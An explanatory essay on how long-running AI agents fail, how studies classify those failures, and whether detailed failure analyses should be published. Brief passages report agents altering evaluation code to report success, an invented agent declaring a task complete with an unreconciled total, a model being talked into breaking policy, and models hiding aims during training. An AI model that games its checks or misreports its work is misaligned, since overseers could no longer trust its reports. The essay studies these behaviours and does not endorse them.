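# Failure analyses of long-running AI agents: what they prove, what they help to repair, and how much to publish

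## How long-running agents fail and how the failures are classified

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool, sees the result and chooses again, until it stops or something stops it. Companies use agents to repair software, run operating-system workflows, navigate websites and query databases. Agents do well on short jobs but fail far more often on jobs that need dozens or hundreds of dependent steps. Several research groups have read the records of such failures and sorted them into types, including Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*.

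The model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and prompts and runs the loop. It executes the commands the model chooses, returns the output, controls how much of the earlier history the model sees, and ends the run at a step limit. A transcript is the full record of one run: messages, actions, tool outputs and, where available, the model's reasoning. Papers also call it a "trajectory" or "trace".

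Long tasks are difficult partly because the chance of making a mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, needs all n steps and never repairs a mistake, it finishes with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so when a run fails, it is often useful to ask why the agent did not repair the mistake that caused the failure.

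### A run that goes wrong at step three

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to add up a company's 2025 sales from three regional files, leave out refunded orders, reconcile the total with the ledger and write it in a report. The scaffold gives the agent a command line and a file reader.

1. The agent lists the folder and finds files for north, south and west, plus the ledger.
2. It opens the north file and notes the column names.
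3. It writes a script that merges all three files by those names. The south file uses different names, and the script returns "south: 0 rows read". The agent records the merge as done.
4. It removes the refunds and adds up the rest, which gives 610,000.
5. It opens the ledger and finds 905,000.
6. It runs the script again and gets 610,000.
7. It runs the script a third time, with the same result.
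8. It renames a variable, runs the script and gets 610,000.
9. It writes 610,000 to the report.
10. It announces that the task is complete and stops.

Steps 6 to 8 are looping, which means the agent repeats an action or group of actions without making progress. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for looping by checking whether one stretch of k steps repeats the k steps just before it with no observable progress. Here k is 1. The progress condition matters because an agent can have good reason to repeat an action, such as checking whether a slow download has finished.

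Step 10 is premature termination, because the agent stops before it has met the conditions for finishing, one of which was that the total should match the ledger. Bi and colleagues test for this failure by comparing the agent's last output with the conditions for finishing in the instructions.

Poor error recovery means that an agent receives evidence of a mistake but does not go back to the cause. This happened twice in this run, once with the "0 rows" message and once with the gap of 295,000. It is separate from the mistake itself, since a better agent could have made the same mistake at step 3 and corrected it at step 6. It also overlaps with looping, because an agent that recovers badly may rerun a broken script.

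Weak planning is a fault in how the agent breaks the job into parts. The plan may leave out a step, put steps in the wrong order, or use a method that cannot work. This agent set out to merge three files after looking at only one, and its plan had no step for counting the rows afterwards.

A reader can find all four failures in ten steps. If they may record only one, they have to choose which, and most of the work of designing a taxonomy goes into making that choice consistent.

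### Making a taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories into which researchers sort the failures they observe. Researchers first choose which failed runs to read, and this choice affects every later step. If most of those runs are command-line tasks, the failure counts will mainly describe command-line tasks, even if the paper's title suggests a broader scope.

The next step is to write a codebook, which gives each category a definition, some typical signs and a rule for doubtful cases. Researchers usually read a batch of transcripts, describe the failures in free text, merge recurring descriptions and clarify the boundaries between categories. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints its codebook in full. Its "memory issues" category, for instance, includes contradicting oneself, asking again for known information and forgetting constraints. The labeller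 must answer "no" when uncertain, which lowers every count. How finely to divide failures is largely a matter of taste. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) compiles fifteen failure modes from the literature and treats looping and the collapse of multi-step plans as one, while a study of September 2026 has 88 categories.

Then somebody has to do the labelling. People are slow at this, and the longest transcripts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so most groups have people label a small sample and hand the rest to a language model acting as judge. To see whether the codebook works, they measure how often two labellers agree. The usual measure is kappa:

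κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose two people label 40 runs and agree on 28 (70%), when chance alone would have produced 23% agreement. Then κ is 0.47 / 0.77, or 0.61.

Two labellers can apply the codebook the same way, and so get a high kappa, while both miss the real cause. To test whether a labeller finds the real cause, Bi and colleagues took successful runs, injected a known fault into each so that the task failed, and kept 303 of the resulting runs after checking them by hand. A plain model judge, with the list of ten categories in its prompt, identified the right category in 18% to 21% of these runs and the exact step in 2% to 4%. Blind guessing would get the category right in about 10% of runs, since the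 faults were spread roughly evenly over the ten categories.

Their own tool, AgentScope, did better with the same two underlying models, identifying the correct category in 42% to 46% of cases and the correct step in 28% to 31%. It first rebuilds the transcript as a graph of steps, then checks for each failure type separately. The test favours the tool because the faults and the checks were based on the same ten categories, yet more than half of its labels were still wrong. On 184 naturally failed runs that another group had labelled by hand, its lead in finding the exact step was smaller, and mostly disappeared when the underlying model was GPT-5.1.

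Some of that disagreement arises because no judge alone can tell the first error from its consequences. Bi and colleagues describe one of the hand-labelled runs, in which an agent had to collect details about television series from the web. The labellers marked step 4 as the mistake because the agent retrieved a page of search results and extracted nothing from it. That step was weak, but the run could have recovered from it. At steps 11 and 15, the agent was repeatedly clicking the same page and learning nothing new, even after receiving clearer instructions. The run ended when a content filter raised an error in the software coordinating the agents.

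Three answers to "why did it fail?" are defensible here. Bi and colleagues prefer the "decisive error", the one that best explains the bad outcome, to the first mistake because, they argue, strong agents often correct their early mistakes. That seems right for most purposes, but the labeller must judge what would have happened without the error, which a transcript does not show.

### "The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?"

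In an April 2026 study that shows the whole procedure at scale, Wang and colleagues examined where and why agents break down as tasks get longer. They needed a measure of task length that does not depend on the agent, because an inefficient agent can take fifty actions on a simple task. They define the intrinsic horizon, H*, as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal policy would need to complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, however many clicks a particular agent takes.

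They then lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into one task, so that H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s), where Δ grows with the extension level s. In the operating-system tasks, each level typically adds one or two permission checks. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one workflow, whose horizon is the sum of the original horizons plus a term ε(s) for the extra work of switching between goals and checking that one has not disturbed another.

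The resulting set has more than 700 tasks in four domains: websites, operating-system commands, database queries, and a simulated pair of robot arms that move coloured cubes. For the website and operating-system domains, the researchers started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run, so that later failures would come from the added length. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, two models from 2025 that newer ones now far outperform.

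Success rates fell as tasks got longer in every domain, more abruptly than gradually. Performance on operating-system and database tasks held up for several extension levels, whereas performance on web tasks collapsed after very small extensions. On robot-arm tasks, the GPT agent's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at longer lengths, and the Claude agent's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

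To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues borrowed a scheme from manufacturing, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which separates faults in a process from faults in a design. They combined it with a review of earlier papers and arrived at seven categories. Four of them concern the process, that is, what happens during the run:

- **Environment.** The surroundings change or misbehave, or the agent does not notice what state they are in. A command fails for lack of permission and the agent carries on as though it had worked.
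- **Instruction.** The request is ambiguous, or the agent loses a qualifier such as "except" or "only if".
- **Planning error.** The agent divides the task wrongly, puts the parts in the wrong order or picks a wrong action.
- **History error accumulation.** A small early mistake stays in the working material and distorts later steps.

The other three concern the design of the agent:

- **Memory limitation.** Something the agent needs has dropped out of the text that the model can see.
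- **Catastrophic forgetting.** The agent stops applying an earlier constraint that is still in view. (In the fuller definition an overfull context can also cause this, which blurs the border with memory limitation.)
- **False assumption.** The agent treats a general pattern as true of this case and does not check.

Wang and colleagues studied 3,132 agent runs, of which 1,995 failed. Two experts independently labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.61. Agreement between the model judge and one human labeller on 40 runs was 0.84. The judge then labelled the rest of the failed runs.

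| Domain | Runs | Success | Failed runs | Largest categories among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 1,282 | planning 36.7%, instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory 15.1% |
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | 582 | planning 74.9%, environment 11.3%, memory 6.2% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 78 | planning 94.9% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | 53 | planning 79.3%, false assumption 7.5% |

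The two models also failed differently at the same work. On operating-system tasks, 57.7% of the GPT agent's failures were planning errors and 24.6% were memory limitations. The Claude agent's most common failure categories were environment (44.3%) and instruction (23.4%). If those labels are accurate, a repair that helped one agent might do little for the other.

It is less clear how far the agreement figures hold up. They cover forty runs, which are 2% of the failures. A category that makes up 2% of cases would appear about once in a sample that small, so the figures provide almost no information about rare categories. The judge agreed with one person more than the two people agreed with each other, but this may only mean that it learned that person's interpretation.

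The set-up nearly guarantees the 94.9% for the robot arms. The model wrote one complete plan and the simulator executed it, so the model never saw a result it could respond to and could get little wrong except the plan. Almost two thirds of all the failures are operating-system runs, so any pooled percentage mainly reflects those runs.

Wang and colleagues also conclude more than their counts support. They call catastrophic forgetting a dominant bottleneck, but their breakdown by model shows that it can account for at most 2.5% of the GPT agent's failures and 4.4% of the Claude agent's. They argue that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, but they break the labels down only by domain and model, not by length. History error accumulation, the category closest to poor error recovery, has a share of 0.1% in the operating-system domain, which is a single run, and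 zero elsewhere. It would be surprising if an agent had made things worse by building on its own mistake in only one of 1,995 runs. The labels more probably record what started each failure.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other. One chart puts the three design categories at 27.5% of failures, while the breakdown by model (20.8% for GPT, 6.6% for Claude) gives about 15%. Planning errors make up 51% of all failures when added up by domain and 57% when added up by model. One caption names two older models instead of the ones in the text. These inconsistencies don't overturn the broad result that planning was the most common label and that success fell steeply with task length, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

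### One run, several labels

This scheme has no separate categories for looping and early stopping, two of the failures people mention first. Wang and colleagues classify an agent that keeps clicking a dead button under history error accumulation. Their definition of false assumption covers both "infinite repetition" and "premature termination". Planning errors also include stopping too early, as well as an incident in which two agents relayed messages to each other endlessly. Readers therefore can't tell from the totals how often these agents loop.

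Luo and colleagues classify failures differently. They had five models play three exploration games with hidden rules. In one, the agent walks around a ten-by-ten grid and has to work out what each of five letters does to its score and energy. In another, it crossbreeds alien organisms with three sets of genes. Their eight categories are repetitive looping, premature convergence, incoherent planning, misaligned tool usage, memory issues, uncontrolled experiments, error propagation and environment mis-modelling.

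One run can fall into several of these categories. Someone studying web forms would probably not have thought of "uncontrolled experiments", where the agent changes several things at a time and cannot tell which of them mattered. The group drew up the categories by reading transcripts, then had Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the five models under test, apply them. They give no agreement figure where they describe that step.

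Luo and colleagues also classify failures by two root causes. One is "in-context locking", in which the agent becomes stuck in its early habits and assumptions, and the other is a gap in the model's basic capabilities. They attribute repetitive looping to locking alone, incoherent planning and memory issues to capability gaps, and premature convergence to either. However, they assign these causes to categories of failure, and nobody established the cause in each individual run.

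In one of their experiments, on the grid game, GLM-4.5 scored 34.4% with one hidden rule and 5.62% with five. They take this as a sign that the agent fails because of the task's length more than its difficulty. But the score is the share of available rules that the agent found. It found an average of 0.34 rules when there was one and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five, so the score fell mostly because there were more rules to find. An agent that gets lost over a long task could produce this pattern, but so could one that occasionally finds an easy rule and never gets further.

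Bi and colleagues classify failures by the part of the agent's operation in which they appear, but have no category for planning. Reasoning covers wrong context, insufficient context, context miss (the agent overlooks information it already had) and failure to follow instructions. Control flow covers step loops, premature termination and continuing after the final answer. Action covers using a tool that does not match the stated intention, calling a tool incorrectly and getting an error from a tool.

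Applied to the sales run, the three codebooks give roughly this:

| What happened | Wang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned the merge after reading one file | planning error | incoherent planning | no category |
| Passed over "0 rows read" (step 3) | environment | misaligned tool usage | execution failure or context miss |
| Reran the same script (steps 6–8) | history error accumulation | repetitive looping | step loop |
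| Stopped with the ledger unreconciled (step 10) | planning error or false assumption | premature convergence | premature termination |

Another reader might fill in a few of these cells differently, because the studies use different labels. The label given to most failures in one study does not exist in another, so nobody can compare their percentages to conclude that agents plan better than they did. The frequencies in the fault-injection set are even less informative, because the researchers chose them.

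### Evidence of a limit, and a list of repairs

People read these tables for two purposes. The first is to learn what agents cannot yet do. Wang and colleagues, for example, argue from their results that larger models alone are unlikely to remove the main failures. In safety work, such results can support an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe enough because it is not capable of causing the harm in question.

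The second purpose is repair, for which the same paper recommends planning in layers, checking and correcting plans during the run, and memory that brings old constraints back into view. Luo and colleagues implemented a repair. After seeing that agents did no better, and sometimes worse, with more steps, they changed the scaffold so that it clears the history when the model's context is nearly full and has the agent reread its own notes. They report that agents then benefited more from extra steps.

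Someone who doubts that a failure reflects a real limit needs the transcripts, the codebook and the details of the scaffold to check it. An engineer who wants to fix the failure needs much the same material. Publishing it helps both of them, so if the task is dangerous, the publisher has to decide how much to release.

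## The case for publishing failure analyses in detail

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) makes the fullest argument for releasing a great deal. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped set up ARC Evals, a team (now an independent organisation called METR) that tests whether AI models are becoming capable of catastrophic harm. He wrote the post at the team's request and warned that it was more an outline of his view than a complete argument.

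He claims that sharing information about what AI systems can and cannot do makes powerful AI less risky, even if it also draws more investment into the field. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, the results of particular agents, and discussions of those agents' qualitative strengths and weaknesses. He also wanted them to share details of agent design, even small improvements on the state of the art, when they can't easily separate those details from the results. For example, if an evaluator's scaffold makes an agent count its rows after every merge, and this doubles its score on bookkeeping tasks, the evaluator can't explain the score without revealing that step.

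ARC Evals was more cautious at the time. It had just described some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any in-depth discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually become "considerably more liberal" about sharing all of these.

### The cost of being taken by surprise

He mainly argues that people prepare badly for dangers they underrate. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend little on protecting it from thieves, because the case for tight security depends on what a thief could do with the model. He expects governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, unless a dramatic accident comes first. Even a cautious company can make mistakes, such as assuming that its model cannot distinguish a test from real use. He was thinking mostly of the few years after 2023, since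 he expected the dangers to become more obvious with time. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR co-founder Beth Barnes told Filan that METR similarly aims to keep dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise.

Publishing agents' failures in detail can help guard against underestimating them, because a low score doesn't show how close an agent came or whether the test was fair. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. It comes from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles an airline's customers under a written policy. Thirteen models averaged 20.8% on a strict measure, the share of tasks an agent would get right five times out of five. After reading the logs, the researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine the official answer contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated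 customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks the average was 40.0%.

Nearly all of that rise is arithmetic. The two averages imply that the agents passed under 2% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues dropped, so the correction is only as good as their judgement that those tasks were faulty. A sceptic would need the logs to check it. (Another group had already found many of the same faults.)

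In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reports a larger error in Meta's tests of hacking ability. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, meaning they worked harder to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. The score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. He notes that the model still wasn't dangerous, but that Meta's reasons for saying so were wrong.

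### Who learns more, outsiders or engineers

Christiano accepts that publication can also speed up AI development. People who find out that agents are better than they thought may invest more, and researchers who understand an agent's limits may do more effective work. But he thinks the counterfactual uplift, meaning the progress developers would not have made without publication, is small compared with what outsiders gain.

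One reason is that people who work with language models every day already have a good feel for them, while officials and scientists in other fields do not. Another is that the companies most eager to build larger models were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. He thought policy was more sensitive to clear evidence and expert agreement.

He also doubts that many useful ideas depend on a particular publication. Chain of thought, having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3.

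This argument applies better to a headline result than to a detailed failure analysis. Officials learn most of what they need from the news that agents can now complete a day-long job, and they are unlikely to read a codebook with 88 categories of error, though engineers might well read it. Christiano thought most of the acceleration came through interest and investment, because recent progress had depended more on scale and efficiency than on a detailed understanding of what models get wrong. But a failure analysis would speed up progress mainly by improving that understanding, so his conclusion applies only if developers already know most of what it contains.

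### Readable agents

Christiano next argues that even if publication speeds up the development of agents, this may do no harm, because agents are a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI.

Developers can train one large model on final results and let it find its own method, or they can have a weaker model work through steps that people can read and check. Christiano worries far more about AI trained on final results. In the step-by-step agent he has in mind, the model predicts at each step what a person would do, so it would tend to avoid a plan that people would reject. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he thinks a weaker model is less likely to behave well in training while hiding other aims. Readable steps also let people inspect the work and intervene. When the sales agent lost a regional file, its transcript showed "south: 0 rows read",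 whereas a model that went straight from the files to the total would have left only a wrong number.

All this applies to agents that actually work through readable steps, and he says it has little bearing on systems that developers optimise end to end. He also expected agents to become about as useful as people before they seriously gamed their scores, but Kirgis and colleagues list agents that altered evaluation code to report success.

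He does not recommend faster work on agents. His "personal tentative guess" is that better agent design is good on balance, but he would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it for safety's sake, because companies will do that work anyway.

### Neglected agents

His other reason for tolerating faster progress on agents is that neglecting them now could lead to a sudden jump later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agent design, and agent design mattered a lot to performance, many easy improvements would be left unmade. Christiano calls this an "overhang". Once agents became more profitable, companies would invest heavily and make all of those improvements within a short time, on top of much stronger models. Working on agents now means making some of the easy improvements early, which leaves fewer for later and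 slows progress then.

He illustrates the idea with an imaginary history in which a larger research community trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more computers but worse ones. He thinks the world would be safer, because developers would have found it very hard to increase spending much further and governments could have regulated further progress more easily. By 2023, however, he thought that speeding up AI in general was harmful on balance, because society had begun to put serious effort into understanding AI and adapting to it.

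The argument is stronger if agents are closer to being dangerous than people think. He writes that if existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffold, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow progress beyond GPT-4.

### A day now for half a day later

Christiano guesses that if better agent design brings AI progress forward by one day, later progress will take about half a day longer. It slows because developers have already used up some of the easy improvements. The world loses a day now and regains about half a day later, when AI is more powerful, so AI reaches any given later stage about half a day sooner.

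He thinks a later day is worth about twice as much as a present one, and perhaps much more. Researchers will then have systems closer to the dangerous ones to study, and more people will be working on the problem. If r is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day measured in present days, the net effect of the trade is

net = r × v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the net is zero. Christiano is "sympathetic to a broad range of estimates" for r, from 0 to 0.9, and the answer changes a good deal within it:

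| Days given back (r) | Later day worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At his value of 2 for a later day, the trade is a net benefit only when r is above 0.5. If every value of r in his range were equally likely, the average would be a loss of a tenth of a day. The last column allows for his remark that later days may be worth much more than double, and there the trade breaks even when only a quarter of a day comes back. If a later day is worth no more than a present one, the trade doesn't break even at any value of r in his range.

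The value of r could also be negative. Christiano points out that it must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the future forward by exactly a day. It should be positive in neglected areas and negative in well-funded ones. So his figure of 0.5 depends on how neglected agent design was in 2023, and by the same reasoning it should fall as companies spend more on agents. Some people believe that progress has momentum, so that a day gained now leads to further gains. Christiano disagrees, but says the issue isn't completely straightforward.

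These figures leave out any safety advantage of readable agents. They also leave out what the public learns, which he thinks accounts for most of the benefit.

### "Five to ten times"

Christiano estimates that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities in general are 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration, though he calls this a "wild guess". His guess rests on another estimate of his, that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

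Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and better understanding alone would cut it to 7%. If, as he guesses, the benefit is 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress, that harm adds back 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, and the risk ends up between 7.3% and 7.6%. If the benefit were only half the harm, faster progress would add 6 points and the risk would rise to 13%. He doesn't derive the ratio from anything, so someone who accepts all his reasoning could still choose a different one. Nor does the ratio follow from the day-for-half-a-day trade, where the harm is zero on his central figures.

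The ratio also covers a broad category of information. A score and a set of annotated transcripts may have quite different ratios, and the ratio for the transcripts is probably lower if outsiders mostly read the score.

A reader can at least accept one half of his case without the other. Someone who thinks better agents are dangerous can still favour publication because surprise worries them more. It is also possible to doubt that governments pay attention to evaluations and still think that faster progress on agents does little harm.

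### Publishing so that others can check

More recent arguments for disclosure rely less on public understanding and more on letting outsiders check companies' claims. When a company reports that its model failed a dangerous task, outsiders have to trust the company unless they can see how hard it tried to get the model to succeed. Stein-Perlman read the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman asks companies to report their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds.

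Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* likewise calls for enough concrete information for outside experts to evaluate AI companies' safety claims. It quotes an analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's biology tests whether o1-preview met the company's own definition of high risk. Publication can also improve the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing lets third parties examine the methods and learn from them.

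Kirgis and colleagues go further, asking companies to treat the release of logs as the "default expectation" whenever their announcement of a model relies on its scores. They ask the same of benchmark creators and large leaderboards, because logs contain information that scores leave out. On the airline test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

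However, they would allow limits on who sees the logs. Companies will object that logs expose trade secrets, invade privacy or leak test answers into future training data, so the paper proposes anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. It also replies to three objections: that better benchmarks would make logs unnecessary, that only outcomes matter, and that reading logs at scale is expensive and unreliable. The worry that logs would help developers build more capable agents is not one of the three, so the paper supports Christiano on the value of transcripts but not on the downsides of releasing them.

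In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence the public needs. After a pilot assessment in early 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. An evaluator can't decide on its own what to disclose. Barnes told Filan that METR had done its evaluations with companies under non-disclosure agreements and needed their permission to publish related research.

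Stein-Perlman wants more disclosure, but he wrote in a comment under his own post that he doubted evaluation results would much affect companies' decisions, and that he didn't "really see" them helping governments either. If he is right, little would change even if outsiders could check a company's claims, and disclosure would lose much of the benefit that Christiano expects.

### Acting alone

One objection would apply even if Christiano's estimates were right. Several groups may hold the same sensitive finding, and any one of them can publish it. If each group relies on its own estimate of the risk, the group with the lowest estimate decides for everyone. A small group should therefore not publish when most people who have thought about the matter think it shouldn't.

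Christiano accepts this rule but thinks it doesn't count against sharing. He believes that most researchers who think about AI safety support sharing. He suspects that most effective altruists may too, although he expects them to be among the most sceptical. He also knew of no clear written case against sharing that addressed considerations like his. He would become more doubtful if he learned that a relevant community was mostly opposed.

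He offers no survey to support this. The lack of a written case is weak evidence of agreement, because people who think discussing AI capabilities is risky may be reluctant to publish long arguments about it.

Christiano also sees no safe default when experts disagree, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do might itself lead to catastrophe. He would decide on the best estimate of harms and benefits. This answers anyone who thinks withholding does no harm, but it doesn't address the fact that a group can release a withheld transcript a year later and cannot take back a published one.

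## The case for withholding them

The case for withholding failure analyses starts with who uses published measurements. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, a June 2026 blog post, takes METR's time-horizon graph as its example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR timed people on tasks lasting from a few seconds to about ten hours, ran models on the same tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The post's author built one task in METR's suite and now feels "less proud" of such work.

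The author thinks the graph is more useful to AI companies and their investors than to the public. If AI replaces human labour, the companies, investors and suppliers make the money, and everyone else risks unemployment or something much worse. A measurement that mostly helps the industry therefore leaves the public worse off. The author adds that people who use AI every day already know roughly what it can do, though their impression may be six months out of date.

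### What investors did with the graph

The main evidence is *2026: This is AGI*, an essay that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in January 2026. In it, two partners call the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cite METR for it. They start from agents that work reliably for about 30 minutes, assume that this time doubles every seven months, and so expect agents to do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, uses METR's chart in a similar way in *Software, meet your new user*, which presents long-running agents as an opportunity for founders. A New York Times article, which appeared in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores.

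Nobody has measured how much the graph affected investment. The author infers an effect from venture capitalists' habit of following one another. Sequoia's essay also relies on what coding agents were already doing for customers, which investors could see without METR's help. The essay uses the seven-month rate, although METR researcher David Rein had already told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that his low-confidence best guess was now four months. A firm that had based its plans on METR's data would probably have used the newer figure, so Sequoia may just have wanted support for an investment it already favored.

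The author concedes that governments seem to learn from evidence like the graph, and calls this the best counter-argument. They aren't sure that governments draw the right conclusions, but find it plausible that a government serves its citizens better than a private company does. In the end, they think the graph gives more power to governments, investors and AI companies at the public's expense, which "might or might not be net-positive".

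The public may also learn more from the graph than this argument implies. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says he thinks METR's methods are badly flawed, but he quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

### Moore's law

The author's other argument is that a published trend can become a target. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. In 2000 he said his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly, so they all invested enough to keep up. The author thinks the time-horizon graph similarly helps to cause the progress it predicts. This could happen even if no company trained its models on METR's tasks or tried to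 raise its score, though the author believes some do try to raise it.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. Moore could direct Intel's spending, whereas METR is a non-profit that decides no company's budget.

A reader who commented on the post gave two other reasons to doubt it. The graph came out on 19 March 2025, so it can't have influenced earlier models, up to and including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The faster, four-month trend that Rein described also begins before the graph, with models from 2024, which supports the commenter's point. But the date doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy after publication.

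The commenter also argued that progress follows compute (the computing power that goes into a model), along with data and model size. On this view, the relation between compute and ability is closer to a law of physics than to Moore's law, because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. However, such a law only predicts what a company gets for a given amount of compute, not how much it will buy. Rein told Filan that growing spending on compute may cause the whole trend, and that he sees the trend as closer to an economic model, driven by competing firms. If he is right, a graph that attracts investment could speed progress up a little, because the investment would pay for more compute.

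### From the score to the obstacle

The argument against general measurement therefore depends on an effect on investment that nobody has measured. A more specific argument against publishing failure analyses doesn't depend on that effect. A developer can learn from a failure analysis what is keeping an agent from reaching a goal, whereas a score shows only how far the agent is from it.

Suppose an evaluator reports that the sales agent described earlier fails 60% of bookkeeping tasks. A rival developer learns that there is room for improvement. If the evaluator adds that most of the failed runs went wrong when the agent ignored a "0 rows read" message, the rival can change its scaffold to make its agent stop and investigate whenever a file returns no rows. That might take an afternoon, with no new model and almost no compute.

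METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). From this result, an official can learn that models still lack some of the judgement that research requires. Detailed notes on what was wrong with each design would add little for the official, but a developer could use them as marking criteria. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is hard to apply where success is ill-defined, as Newsroom America points out, and the notes would help to define it.

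Scaffold builders already work from lists of models' weaknesses. Sequoia describes their job as designing around "known limitations", for instance by passing notes from one stretch of work to the next when the model's memory fills up. It sees this as work for application companies and leaves reinforcement learning at scale to the large laboratories. Many developers who could never afford to train a leading model could therefore use a failure analysis, which would save them the slow, error-prone work of diagnosing failures from transcripts.

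Details about the tasks can help developers too. *How to game the METR plot* notes that HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, comes with a public description of every task. Only a few of the tasks took people between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. The author concludes that a company could raise its time horizon by training on such contests. The argument doesn't depend on any company having done this, and a higher score wouldn't prove that a model had improved at anything else. But a company that trained its model this way would make it more dangerous by making it better at breaking into computers.

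The specific argument is strongest when a failure analysis supports an inability argument. A company might show that its agent can't carry out a dangerous task because it loses track of its plan halfway through. If other developers read the analysis and fix the same weakness in their own agents, the inability argument no longer holds for those agents, and publication will have contributed to that. Rein told Filan that METR worries most about AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up, which is one reason it tests software engineering and machine learning. An account of why agents fail at those tasks would show developers what to fix to automate AI research.

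*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* exempts evaluations that push AI in a good direction. For example, a test of how easily people can monitor a model encourages companies to build models that are easier to monitor. Failure analyses of looping or weak planning push towards more capable agents. The argument for withholding applies much less to analyses of agents that hide their mistakes from users.

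The commenter's replies do little to weaken this version of the argument. The date of METR's graph is irrelevant to it. If most progress comes from compute, a failure analysis adds less to progress than its critics fear, but a developer can still change a scaffold without buying more compute. Christiano's claim that developers already know most of what outsiders could tell them would answer the argument, if true.

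### What MIRI kept back

Some AI safety organisations chose secrecy long before today's agents existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very powerful AI aligned with human interests, announced in Soares (2018), *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI withheld the technical details of a new line of research, which included a search for alternatives to the standard way of training AI that would be transparent from the start.

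Soares's main reason was that nobody could predict what the ideas would lead to. He gives two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so users know how large the error might be. It doesn't make computers any faster, so an AI safety idea of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares didn't know which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and it might take years to find out, so he preferred to wait before publishing.

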